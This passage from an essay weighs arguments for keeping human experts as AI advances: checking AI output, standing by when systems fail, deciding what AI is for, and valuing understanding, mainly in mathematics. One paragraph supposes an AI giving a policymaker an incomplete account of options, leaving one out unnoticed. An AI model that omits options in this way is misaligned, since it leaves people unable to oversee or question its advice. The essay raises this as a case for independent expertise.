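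People also need a reason to believe that the AI checker works. Sometimes they can rely on its record. Airline passengers trust autopilots without understanding them because crashes are rare and impossible to hide. Where mistakes take years to show, as with a faulty contract or a misleading economic study, there may be no such record. Experts will probably remain useful as checkers longest in this kind of work.

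### Pilots and other reserves

To explain why society needs experts, Koberda gives the example of airline pilots, who still have to take over when the autopilot can't cope. But it is hard to keep experts ready to do this. In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and two of his co-authors cite research on pilots whose manual skills had suffered from too much automation.

American export controls made Claude Fable unavailable for a time in 2026, and the programmers who depended on it could do nothing about it. But the argument for keeping human experts in case AI fails is much stronger for some professions than for others. A hospital needs doctors within hours if its software fails, while new theorems are not that urgent. For mathematics, the strongest form of the argument is Gowers's point that lost expertise would take decades to rebuild. This would justify keeping some mathematicians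 in every major area, though perhaps far fewer than universities now employ.

### Deciding what AI should do

Better AI could make both checking and standing by unnecessary. Deciding what AI is for is different, because some of the questions have no correct answer. Critics of the colonoscopy software, for instance, complain that it mainly finds very small polyps that are unlikely ever to become dangerous. Finding more of them means more removals and laboratory tests. An AI system could estimate the consequences accurately, but whether the extra procedures are worthwhile depends on what patients and taxpayers want.

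Koberda argues that people who receive correct answers but can't question the systems behind them have given up part of their self-government. Experts help because they can see that there is a choice. A health minister with no medical advisers might never learn that the software could have been set to ignore tiny polyps. AI could explain such options too, probably very clearly, but the minister would then depend on the system's own account of them and, without independent experts, would have no way of noticing if it left one out.

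This argument would hold even if AI made no mistakes, but it requires only a modest number of people with broad knowledge and good judgement, and they may not need to be the best at doing the work. It applies more easily to doctors, lawyers and economists than to pure mathematicians, whose results seldom call for a political decision.

### Understanding as a good in itself

The remaining argument is that understanding is worth having for its own sake. In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined PYTHIAGORA, a machine that could tell mathematicians at once whether any statement was true. Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because proofs contain the methods and connections from which new ideas come. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, revives the example and adds that a theorem from an AI model may have a good proof but no recognisable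 history. Unlike Rav's machine, the AI models of 2026 supply proofs as well as answers, and a mathematician who takes the trouble to read those proofs can find new methods in them.

Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, accept that mathematics may no longer need people to advance. They separate the knowledge of results from understanding, making sense of things, and figuring them out. Lean's check of the Riemann proof, for example, gave mathematicians knowledge of the result but not an understanding of why the argument works. Hadari and Koberda argue for "intergenerational epistemic stewardship", in which each generation keeps a tradition of thought alive so that the next can take part in it.

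Their argument is the only one of the four that no improvement in AI could weaken, because it doesn't claim that people are better at anything. Earlier defences often made that claim. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao could still use the ability to explain and defend the thinking behind a proof as a test that separated people from AI, but they were already asking whether mathematicians would have to change the test again.

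The stewardship argument doesn't establish how many people society should pay to understand mathematics. Governments support orchestras even though recordings are cheap and often better played, but they support only a few. The argument is strongest for teaching, because a tradition needs new people in every generation, and for the kind of explanatory writing that Sanderson wants universities to reward. It is weaker for paying people to prove theorems that AI could prove in an afternoon.
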